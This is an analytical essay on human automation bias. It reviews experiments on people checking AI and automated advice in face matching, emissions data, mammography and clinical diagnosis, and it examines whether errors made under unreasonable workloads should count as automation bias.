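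Hua and colleagues also ran an earlier experiment with easier faces. The results pointed in the same direction but were not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that participants had done too well unaided to need much help, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. Their explanation is plausible and fits the finding that hurried searchers benefit from an aid mainly when targets are hard to find. The effect may therefore be small or absent in easier tasks.

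A simple calculation shows how much sense it made to follow the system. Suppose a participant is right 63% of the time, the system is right 92.3% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

(0.923 × 0.37) ÷ (0.923 × 0.37 + 0.077 × 0.63) ≈ 0.88

Even participants who said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer were right only 73.9% of the time. By the same calculation, the system had an 81% chance of being right when it disagreed with them, yet they switched in only about a quarter of these disagreements. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting every verdict from the system, so the main fault was under-reliance, with or without time pressure.

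Following the system after the photographs had gone also does not fit the definition of automation bias very well. Participants could then check the advice only against their memory of two unfamiliar faces, which was poor evidence against a system they knew to be accurate. They might have looked less carefully at the photographs because they knew advice was coming. The experiment cannot rule this out, since nobody did the task without the system.

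At passport control, the traveller and the document are usually still there when the system gives its result. An officer who doubts a match but accepts it without looking again, despite having time to do so, is ignoring available evidence. The participants who switched their answers could not look again, so deferring to the system was sensible in the experiment but could be automation bias at the border.

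## Individual differences

Two passport officers with the same system, queue and deadline may still differ in how often they recheck a doubtful photograph. Some possible reasons last longer than others. Personality traits such as extraversion change slowly, if at all, while attitudes to automation, including trust, can shift after one bad experience. Abilities such as working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds, limit what people can do however hard they try. Expertise is specific to a field, so a radiologist's skill with breast X-rays does not help her check a contract. Confidence is a belief about one's own judgment and can be badly wrong. Fatigue varies from hour to hour, so an officer may check well at nine in the morning and poorly at the end of a night shift.

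An employer could select people for a lasting trait and teach expertise, but would have to manage fatigue through shifts and breaks, because a questionnaire at a job interview cannot show how tired someone will be on a particular night.

### When a novice should defer more

People who rely more on an aid are not necessarily more biased. Suppose an aid that gives yes-or-no answers is right 85% of the time. Working alone, a novice is right 65% of the time and an expert 90%, and everyone's errors are independent. When the novice and the aid disagree, the chance that the aid is right is

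(0.85 × 0.35) ÷ (0.85 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.65) ≈ 0.75

For the expert, the same calculation gives about 0.39. If neither can check any other information, the novice should follow the aid and the expert should not. The novice will then accept every wrong answer the aid gives, but will be wrong 15% of the time instead of 35%.

This novice's decisions alone do not establish automation bias, even though they make the novice look extremely prone to it. The person must also have failed to seek or weigh evidence that was available to them, which can depend on expertise. A faint shadow on a mammogram counts against the software's verdict for someone who can interpret it, but a first-year trainee may see nothing there. A trainee shows the bias if they could have recognised the shadow but never looked, whereas missing it after looking reflects a lack of skill. To tell these apart, researchers need to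 know how accurate each person is without the aid, and preferably what each person looked at.

### Complacency and trust questionnaires

The best-known attempt to predict who will monitor automation badly is the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. They started with 100 statements about automation, and four readers familiar with the concept helped cut these to 16. One statement is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank clerk. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that the scale is mostly about trust in various machines, not monitoring them.

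In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993), Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested 24 non-pilots on a flight simulation with two manual tasks and automated fault monitoring. People who scored higher on complacency potential tended to detect fewer of the faults that the automation had missed. The correlation of −0.42, which made the complacency-potential scale well known, accounts for about 18% of the variation in detection.

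The figure depends on a median split, which divides participants into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. This treats someone just above the median the same as the highest scorer, and the dividing line depends on who takes part. With so few people, one or two different answers could move someone across the line. The correlation is also very imprecise. If all 24 people contributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost nonexistent. If only the 12 people in one half contributed, the interval includes zero.

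Merritt's group could obtain only 12 of the scale's 16 items and gave them to 475 online workers. In the original analysis of 139 people, the items had formed four groups (confidence, reliance, trust and safety). The new answers did not fit well into either four groups or a single overall score. Internal consistency was below 0.4 in three of the groups, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.7. Some items also referred to old technology such as video recorders.

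Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items, which formed two groups, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and the other about whether automation needs watching. Scores on the two were only weakly related (0.14), so people who gladly hand work to a machine are not much more likely than others to think they can leave it unwatched.

Of the two groups of items, only those about watching predicted how often people said they would monitor automation when busy, for instance in a self-driving car, with a simple correlation of −0.38. The paper's abstract gives −0.42, which is a regression coefficient and matches the 1993 figure only by coincidence. The new result does not confirm the earlier one, because the 1993 experiment measured detected faults and the new survey measured stated intentions. Someone who has just agreed that constant monitoring is a waste of time will naturally say,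 a few minutes later, that they would do little of it. The original scale did not significantly predict even these intentions (−0.08).

Trust is hard to compare across studies. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers most often use scales they created themselves, many with only one question. Two studies that report an effect of "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

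### Sceptics and enthusiasts

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, reports a much larger experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. An AI system had supposedly extracted the figures from tables in company reports, though the researchers had prepared them by hand. Each worker saw ten tables and marked the suggested figure for each as correct or incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, depending on the group. The analysis covered the other seven, of which four were incorrect. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

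Workers who were more sceptical about AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than demographics did. The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers.

However, sceptics also rejected more figures that were right. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a general tendency to answer "wrong" raised scores. A worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything.

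The sceptics' advantage could disappear with a better AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures and rejects 15% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 10%. The sceptic is more accurate when four figures in seven are wrong (76% against 73%), but less accurate when only one in 20 is wrong (84% against 89%). In the second case, the sceptic would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong figure were more than 9.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

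The experiment also does not show that scepticism caused the better results. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may read tables more carefully for other reasons. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so sceptics might have been more accurate anyway.

Workers' understanding of the task clearly mattered. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits but only 31% of those that broke the rules on which emissions to count. One suggested figure was right for a technical reason that few workers knew. Only 21% accepted it, and scepticism would not have helped.

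Beck's team also found that fewer corrections do not always mean worse results. Workers who had to type in a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower than the other workers' (68% against 66%).

### Personality, working memory and age

Researchers have had little success finding a personality type that resists automation bias. Extraversion and proneness to boredom have shown weak or no links with monitoring. But small studies can miss a real link. A study of 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.54, but it would need nearly 200 people to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

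Pooling studies helps with this problem. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, combined correlations from existing research to help the US Air Force choose people for highly automated jobs. They concluded that cognitive skills such as working memory are important to performance with automation. The results for personality suggested that a trait's effect depends on other conditions. For example, they explain, if a trait predicts performance because it affects stress during multitasking, it may matter less in a job with little multitasking.

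Working memory could help people catch an aid's mistakes, because an operator has to remember one reading while finding the next, often with another task in between. But Brady and colleagues studied performance in general, and people with good working memory do better at many demanding tasks that involve no automation. To show that working memory protects against automation bias, researchers would need to find that it matters more when an aid gives wrong advice than when people work alone.

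Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, may reduce automation bias because checking automated advice takes effort. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, it seemed to offer some protection overall but not in the experiment on time pressure, so its effect may be modest or depend on having time to think.

The findings on age are mixed. In earlier research with several simultaneous tasks, older adults were more complacent than younger ones only under very high load, perhaps because they have less spare capacity but still enough for lighter loads. In the emissions task, workers aged 35 to 54 and those aged 55 and over accepted fewer wrong figures than those under 35. Older workers may have known more about company reports or taken the task more seriously, so the result does not show that people become more vigilant with age, but it gives employers a reason not to assume that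 older staff are worse at checking AI output.

### Radiologists and experience

Experts also show automation bias, although they should be better than novices at noticing that an aid is wrong. Professional pilots in Mosier's study followed a false fire warning. Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that air traffic controllers were better at noticing that two aircraft were on course to conflict when they had no aid than when they had one that failed to flag the conflict.

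In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports the results for each group.

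In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next.

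The table shows how often readers were right. The first three rows are for BI-RADS ratings and the last two for recommendations.

| Study and readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
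| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. A hospital that looked only at results from a reliable AI system could therefore have trouble telling its novices from its experts until the system made errors.

The falls in accuracy probably overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because right suggestions probably raised accuracy above its unaided level. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not tested the radiologists without AI. If an inexperienced reader would rate half of these mammograms correctly alone, wrong advice would account for only 30 points of the 60-point fall. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy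 significantly below the unaided baseline.

In the study of residents, the researchers randomly decided whether each resident saw a right or a wrong estimate for each case, so harder cases cannot explain why early-stage residents did so much worse with wrong estimates. But this study had no unaided condition either, and the early-stage residents clearly had less skill. Even when the AI was right, they put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group.

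Advanced residents were almost unaffected, although very experienced radiologists were affected. The residents had an easier task because they read written descriptions instead of images. Someone had already found and described the abnormality, so a resident who knew the guidelines could see that the estimate did not fit. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Experience may protect people better when it lets them recognise a contradiction at once than when they first have to find the evidence in an ambiguous image.

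### Confidence in oneself and in the answer

Experienced people are often more confident, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and confidence. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of tumour-cell estimates, experts with more professional experience relied on AI less, as did those who had felt more confident when working alone. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

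These findings are compatible because confidence in an unaided estimate is confidence in oneself, while confidence in an aided estimate may come from the AI. The first result fits Lee and Moray's (1992) research on the balance between trust in automation and self-confidence. People who trust automation more than themselves are more likely to follow it. For the second, Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that people become more confident when several sources give them plenty of information. An expert who has moved towards the AI's figure may feel that two sources agree, even though the expert's estimate is partly copied from the AI's. Relying on the AI may therefore increase confidence, just as confidence may increase reliance.

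The AI improved the experts' estimates on average, so relying on it less was not necessarily better. Self-confidence protects people from bad advice without making them reject good advice only if they are most confident when they are right. Confidence can also be misplaced, as when the most confident participants in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues rejected a system that was much better than they were.

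### Knowledge of AI

Automation bias can vary with how much people know about AI, which is separate from their expertise at the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI, then levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their competence.

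A short introduction to AI might therefore make some people more biased, by replacing their distrust with a little knowledge. But the experiment compared people who already differed in what they knew, and did not follow anyone as they learned more.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that participants from the United States Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. It suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. That may be right, but the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference, because the academy selects its students, who also differ from the public in age and education.

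Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

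Physicians who received only error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, so if the other cases were unaffected, the difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

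The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit other physicians got from correct advice on the same cases. The physicians could check the advice against other resources, so automation bias is a reasonable explanation for at least some of the errors. But the scores do not show how many physicians failed to check and how many checked without finding the mistake.

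### Screening people for resistance

No questionnaire yet seems good enough for an employer to screen out people who are prone to automation bias. Suppose the 1993 correlation of −0.42 were exactly right, and an employer hired the half of applicants with the lowest complacency scores. If both scores and detection followed a bell curve, about 64% of those hired would be better than the median applicant at detecting faults the automation missed, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. With a correlation of −0.2, the figure would be 56%. Applicants would also have an incentive to give the answers the employer wanted, such as disagreeing that watching an automated system is a waste of time.

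A work sample would be more informative. Applicants could review real cases with an aid that sometimes gave wrong advice, and similar cases without it, so that the employer could separate over-reliance from lack of skill. But the test would need many planted errors. With only ten, about a quarter of the time an applicant who catches 50% of errors in the long run would do at least as well as one who catches 70%. Applicants would also be unusually alert during a test, so their results might not predict how well they would check the aid after six months of good advice or at the end of a night shift.

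Task expertise is the best-supported basis for choosing who checks an aid. In both radiology experiments, less experienced readers did worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital could therefore avoid having junior doctors review AI advice alone. It should still expect mistakes from senior doctors, since even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Choosing sceptics seems riskier, because they may reject good advice too.

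Changing the information people receive can help without changing who does the checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings gave them new evidence about which recommendations to doubt, so the improvement does not show that they became more careful in general. A physician who checks only the recommendations rated red may miss an error if the rating models make the same mistake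 as ChatGPT.

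## Is an error made under an unreasonable workload automation bias?

Choosing better reviewers helps only if a good reviewer could do the job. Suppose a benefits officer uses software that recommends approving or rejecting claims, and her office assigns her so many that she has five seconds for each. The software recommends rejecting one claim because it has counted a month's pay twice. A payslip in the file shows the mistake, but the file takes eight seconds to open, and the officer rejects the claim. This looks like a commission error, because she followed wrong advice despite evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that such an error is not always automation bias.

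### The argument in steps

They make the claim in one sentence about unreasonable workloads, and explain a little later what they mean by accessible evidence. They do not set the two out as a single argument, but together they suggest this one:

1. An error is automation bias only if the operator had access to evidence that contradicted the aid. (Stated.)
2. An operator has access to evidence only if someone with the expertise the role calls for could recognise the contradiction with optimal mental effort, and without unreasonable cost to the operator. (Stated in two parts, as a plausible interpretation.)
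3. A workload can make the cost of reaching the evidence unreasonable. (Stated.)
4. An unreasonable workload always does this to the evidence that would have prevented the error. (Reconstruction.)
5. Therefore, an error due to an unreasonable workload is not automation bias. (Stated cautiously: such errors "can be considered to fall outside the concept".)

Without step 4, the argument shows only that some overloaded operators are not showing automation bias. Whether step 4 is true depends on what makes a workload unreasonable, which Jovchevski and colleagues do not define. One workable definition is that a workload is unreasonable if even a competent, diligent operator could not carry out the checks the role demands. The same queue may then be reasonable for an officer who has to check one claim in ten but unreasonable for one who has to check every claim.

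In a footnote about a military targeting system, they also exclude errors by operators who had too little time to act on what they had verified. The five steps don't justify this exclusion. Suppose an officer opens the payslip in time and sees the mistake, but doesn't have the four minutes she needs to enter a correction. Step 1 does not exclude her error, because she had access to the evidence. To exclude it, the argument must also require that the operator could have acted on the evidence.

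### Evidence within reach

Jovchevski and colleagues consider several meanings of "accessible". The officer might be perceptually aware of the payslip because it is open in front of her. It might be procedurally available because office rules let her open the file. Or she might have inferential access, meaning she could work out that the payslip contradicts the software.

They choose inferential access, which seems right. If access required the evidence to be in view, an officer who had time to open the file but never did would have had no access to it, and the category of weak automation bias would disappear. But if access required only permission to open a file, every unread document she was allowed to open would count against her.

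"Optimal" effort is harder to interpret. If it means the most effort a person can make, the officer could read much more evidence by skipping lunch and reading at top speed, and few workloads would be unreasonable. If it means the best use of limited effort across the whole job, then evidence that a well-organised officer would sensibly leave unread counts as inaccessible. This second reading fits better with the concern about the time and effort that checking takes, but it brings back Moray's problem of finding the optimal rate of checking.

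It is also unclear whose burden the test should include. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the burden on the operator, but an officer who spends ten minutes on one file may lose nothing herself while 40 other claimants wait for their money. Their wait should probably count too, since it is the best reason a conscientious officer has for moving on.

Some definitions require access less clearly. Mary Cummings's 2004 definition, which Jovchevski and colleagues quote, covers someone who "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" when accepting a computer's solution as correct. An officer with five seconds does not search, so the definition, read literally, includes her whatever her reason. It excludes her only if she doesn't accept the recommendation as correct, perhaps because she has no opinion about it and is just clearing the queue.

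### Bias as a fault and bias as a tool

Whether the officer is biased also depends on what a bias is. In a 2022 book and in a paper, *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes typical biases as systematic departures from genuine norms. For example, a referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality, and always in the same direction.

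To apply this to the officer, we need a norm that she departs from. An obvious candidate is the duty to examine evidence with reasonable care. If nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, she had no duty to read a file that would not open in time. In that case she departed from no norm, and the exclusion follows. This argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Jovchevski and colleagues do not state.

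If the norm is instead accuracy, the officer counts as biased, because her errors follow the software's and so depart from the norm systematically. Kelly recognises such a norm, according to *Bias*, a critical review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer objects that people who once believed the sun went round the earth were mistaken but not biased, because they were fitting their beliefs to misleading evidence. If that is right, accuracy is the wrong norm for judging the officer too.

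Her office's decisions might still be biased even if she is not. Another review of Kelly's book (Public Discourse, 2023) gives an example of an unbiased process with a biased outcome, in which the reviewer asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of their work and gets one that exaggerates its importance. Similarly, if the software tends to double-count the pay of people with two jobs, the office will wrongly reject those people more often than others, even if none of the officers is biased.

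In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) defends a functional account, on which a bias is an assumption that lets us reach one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, some shaded circles in a flat picture seem to bulge outwards and others to curve inwards. The light reaching the eye fits many possible scenes, and the visual system settles on one by assuming that light comes from above. That assumption is usually correct and we could hardly see without something like it, so a bias can be good or bad on this account.

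The functional account does not imply that errors made under an unreasonable workload should be excluded from automation bias. With five seconds and almost no evidence, the officer has to decide whether the recommendation is right, and she does so by assuming that the software usually is. That assumption functions as a bias, and she needs it more because she has so little time. Since Johnson ties bias to inductive inference, a defender of the functional account could exclude officers who click without inferring anything, but that would cover only some overloaded officers.

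This causes some trouble for Jovchevski and colleagues, who liken the functional account to Skitka and Mosier's explanation of automation bias. As they report it, that explanation traces the bias to limits on how much information people can process. Overload looks like an extreme case of such a limit. They could reply that everyone has limited attention and that a job becomes unreasonable only when its demands exceed what any competent person could manage, but this reply relies on a norm about what we may expect of people, which the functional account leaves out.

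Johnson treats the two accounts as complementary, with Kelly's helping to distinguish bad biases from good ones. If we combine them, the officer has a bias but does nothing wrong by relying on it. Johnson compares the disagreement to an older one in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied mental shortcuts as sources of systematic error, while Gerd Gigerenzer argued that they often work as well as longer deliberation. If the software is right 94% of the time, following it may well be the best thing anyone can do in five seconds. Most researchers use "automation bias" to name a fault, so Kelly's account fits the term better and makes the exclusion easier to defend.

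### Ten minutes, one minute or five seconds

Workload comes in degrees, so the exclusion must distinguish a heavy load from an unreasonable one. Suppose three officers receive the same claim, with a payslip in the file, and all accept a wrong recommendation. One has ten minutes, one has a minute and one has five seconds. A competent officer needs about 40 seconds to open the payslip and compare the figures.

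The officer with ten minutes had plenty of time, so if she accepted the recommendation instead of checking the file, she showed automation bias. The officer with five seconds could not have found the mistake. The officer with a minute could have found it if she had opened the payslip first, but the file also contains five other documents. If half of competent officers working without the software would find the mistake in a minute, then she could have found it, but it's much less clear that anyone should have expected her to.

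Clear cases at both ends show that the distinction is real, just as some people are tall and others short even though no exact height separates them. Someone who has to classify the one-minute error may need more than that, and one option is to compare groups. If half of unaided officers find the mistake in a minute, but only one in ten officers with the software do, the time limit can explain a 50% failure rate and the software seems to explain the other 40 percentage points. This doesn't show which individual officers were biased, since some of those who missed the mistake would have missed it without the software.

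A long queue raises a different problem for step 4. Suppose an officer has one hour to check 100 claims, and each check takes three minutes. She would need five hours to check them all, so her workload is plainly unreasonable, but she could still have checked any particular claim. Step 4 is therefore false as it stands, because an unreasonable workload can make it impossible to check all the evidence even when each piece is accessible.

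Suppose five of the 100 recommendations are wrong. An officer who uses her hour to check 20 claims at random will, on average, catch one error and miss four. If she checks nothing, she will miss all five. The workload accounts for about four of those misses and her neglect for about one, but nobody can tell which error she would have caught.

The argument holds if step 4 covers only operators who make good use of the time they have. For them, checking one more claim would have meant leaving another unchecked that seemed just as important. An officer cannot excuse all her errors by pointing out that she could not have checked everything if she checked nothing, or if she spent her hour on the easiest files and ignored the ones that looked suspicious.

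The exclusion also means that workload can both increase automation bias and eliminate it. As the load grows, people neglect more of the evidence they could have checked, so automation bias increases. Once no check is possible, their errors no longer count as automation bias, even though they may be making more errors than ever. These effects are compatible because people can only neglect a check they could have made.

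### The founding experiments

Skitka's 1999 experiment gave students several tasks at once, as many of the classic experiments did, but the exclusion does not rule it out as evidence for automation bias, because students without the aid did the same tasks and noticed nearly all the events that aided students often missed. A gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds if nobody responded, which was evidently long enough for students who were looking to notice it.

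The aid does not seem to have added to the workload either. Both groups found the tasks about equally difficult and reported similar effort, and their tracking performance did not differ significantly. Skitka concluded that at least the omission errors would not have occurred without an automated aid. The unaided students also read the gauges and map without much trouble, so the aided students could probably have read the information showing that the aid's instructions were false.

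The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh supports the same answer. Participants whose automation varied in reliability found most of the faults it missed while doing the same three tasks as the others, so the workload did not make the faults impossible to find.

However, the errors in that experiment may well not have happened without the workload, because they almost disappeared when people only had to monitor. What the exclusion covers therefore depends on the meaning of "due to". If an error is due to workload whenever a lighter load would have prevented it, the exclusion removes much of the multitasking evidence. It would also remove most negligence, since people with less to do generally make fewer careless mistakes. The exclusion is much more plausible if it covers only errors in which the workload left people unable to check the evidence.

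Even this narrower exclusion casts doubt on some reported cases of automation bias. If nobody has done the same work unaided under the same load, a high error rate could mean either that people neglected the evidence or that they had no chance to look at it.

### Too busy, and too trusting anyway

Suppose two officers each have five seconds and accept the same wrong recommendation. The first reads every file carefully on quiet days. The second accepts every recommendation without reading the file, even when he has the whole afternoon, because he thinks the software is always right. Neither could have found the payslip in five seconds, so by step 1 neither error is automation bias. But it seems odd to blame the second officer's error on his workload, since he would have made it even with enough time.

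He is like the man in John Locke's example who is locked in a room without knowing it, but stays willingly because he enjoys the company. The officer likewise defers willingly, although he could not have checked. It helps to treat automation bias as a tendency, which his quiet days show he has, although today's error is not good evidence of it. Cutting the office's workload would prevent most of her errors, but not most of his.

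Over-trust and overload can also together cause an error that neither would have caused alone. For example, an officer who has one minute and trusts the software a little too much might make an error because she doesn't open the payslip. She would have opened it if she'd had ten minutes, and if she had trusted the software less, she would have used her one minute to look for it. Changing either would have prevented the error, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

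Under the access test, her error can still be automation bias, because she had access to the evidence but relied on the recommendation instead. The workload makes her less blameworthy but doesn't change the kind of error she made. The exclusion therefore doesn't apply just because an operator was overworked, even if the workload contributed to the mistake.

### Taking on too much, or hiding it

Operators sometimes help create their own overload. Suppose an office pays by the claim, and an officer volunteers for twice the normal number. When she reaches the double-counted payslip, she has no time to open the file. Her choice may make her responsible for the error, much as a driver who chose to drink is responsible for reacting slowly. But the error is still not automation bias, because she could not have checked the payslip in the time she had left.

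Her reason for volunteering matters, though. If she took on the extra claims because she assumed the software would catch every problem, she relied on it too much when she planned her day. A manager who halves the staff after a few months of good results also relies on it too much. In both cases the over-reliance comes before the error, and in the second the manager over-relies and someone else makes the error.

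Another officer, who had no say in her workload, may mark every claim as "reviewed" to hide that she cannot cope, perhaps because she fears losing her job. Her records then make the workload look reasonable, so when an error comes to light, it looks as if she had time to check the claim and failed to.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe a gap between work as people imagine it and work as they do it. A rule that officers must verify every recommendation belongs to imagined work, and officers may not have time to follow it. People often fill the gap with their own workarounds. In a study of operating theatres that Hollnagel and Dekker cite, anaesthetic teams could follow rapid changes in blood pressure on a new display only after an elaborate set-up. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to recreate it before each operation.

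Like the anaesthetists' workaround, the officer's false "reviewed" marks keep an unworkable system running. But the workaround let the anaesthetists watch their patients, while her marks only conceal that nobody is checking. Judging whether her load was unreasonable would require finding out how long the checks really take, and her willingness to sign for them is very weak evidence of that.

### Complacency as a folk model

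Calling an operator biased can shift blame from the person who set the workload to the person who had to cope with it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raised a related concern in *Human factors and folk models*, where they argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that looks like a scientific explanation. They objected that such models replace one label with another without breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure. They also argued that folk models cannot be falsified and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

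"Automation bias" could become circular in the same way. An investigator might say that the officer missed the payslip because she was biased, then cite the missed payslip as proof of her bias. The access test helps to break this circle, because the investigator has to establish separately that she could have found the evidence. But excluding errors made under an unreasonable workload could also make the concept harder to falsify. If a study finds that very busy people show no sign of automation bias, or show a great deal of it, a defender of the concept can always say that the workload was unreasonable and the case doesn't count. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide what workload is unreasonable before they see the results.

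Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 to this paper and an earlier one by Dekker and David Woods, defending the concepts of situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that all three are distinct from performance, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that claims about them can be falsified. The abstract of their reply does not mention complacency, so it doesn't directly answer the main example. Manzey's life-support experiments come closer, because they recorded checking separately from errors and found more checking than a simple account of complacency would predict.

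In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), de Boer and Dekker tested Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency and automation bias against one in which people misunderstand what the automation is doing. They used a survey of 200 airline pilots, 180 of whom described a time when the automation had surprised them. Of these, 59% said their trust had not changed afterwards, although de Boer and Dekker took Parasuraman and Manzey's model to predict a considerable fall. Pilots named too much trust or complacency as a cause in 38 cases, which the paper gives as 12%.

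The 12% figure makes over-trust look rarer than it was, because it is a share of all 315 causes the pilots gave, and they could name several for each event. Pilots cited over-trust in 38 of the 180 events, or about 21%, compared with 63% in which they blamed a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpreted those malfunctions as failures to understand the system, since aviation systems are very reliable, but the pilots had not described them that way. A survey of surprises also leaves out every problem the pilot never noticed, and complacency would matter most in those cases.

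De Boer and Dekker derived predictions from a model of complacency and reported that their survey data did not fit those predictions. Whatever this result shows about pilots, it is hard to reconcile with the charge that no evidence could count against the concept. The charge applies better to investigators who use the word "complacency" without measuring how operators check the automation.

### Who gets the blame

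Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, so calling an overloaded officer biased would suggest that she ought to have done better. An accident report might try to avoid this by using the word neutrally, as when we call a coin biased. Kelly allows for a neutral sense, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one. Even if the word has a neutral sense, an officer who reads that her bias caused a wrongful rejection is unlikely to take it that way. Kelly observes that accusations of bias often provoke countercharges, so she may well reply that the manager is biased.

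The exclusion protects her from that accusation, but it could also wrongly excuse others. Almost everyone at work is busy, so an officer who never opens a file could claim that she had no time. A manager might like that explanation too, because "workload" can sound like something that happened to the office without anyone having decided on it.

Neither problem is a good reason to change the classification. Whether an error was automation bias depends on what the operator could have checked and why she didn't. Responsibility for the error also depends on who set the workload, who knew about it and who could have changed it. An officer who showed no automation bias might still deserve blame for falsifying her records, and a manager who rewarded officers for speed might share the blame for an error that was automation bias.

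### Deadlines, punishment and lack of training

The same argument applies to extreme time limits. If a file takes eight seconds to open and the officer has five, the officer can't read it in time, whether the shortage comes from a long queue or a countdown on a single claim. It also doesn't matter who or what imposed the limit. An air defence crew may have only seconds because a missile is moving fast, and they are as unable to check the evidence as if a manager had set the deadline. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the Patriot shootings among the costs of automation bias, but by their own test, whether the shootings count as automation bias depends on how much the crews could have checked and done in the time they had.

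A deadline alone does not stop an error from counting as automation bias. Some of the pathologists in Rosbach's study are counted as showing strong automation bias even though half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. This is consistent with excluding errors made under an unreasonable workload if ten seconds was enough to judge the image, or if the pathologists still remembered their earlier correct estimates.

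Punishment for disagreeing with an aid is different because people can usually still examine the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. They say that this deference does not come from automation bias. That seems right, but the five steps do not explain why, since these judges could examine the evidence. Their deference is excluded because of its motive, as is any defensive deference.

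The original argument does apply if an employer punishes people for looking at the evidence. Suppose an office cuts an officer's pay each time she opens a file, so that opening ten files costs her a day's wages. That cost may be unreasonable even if she has plenty of time.

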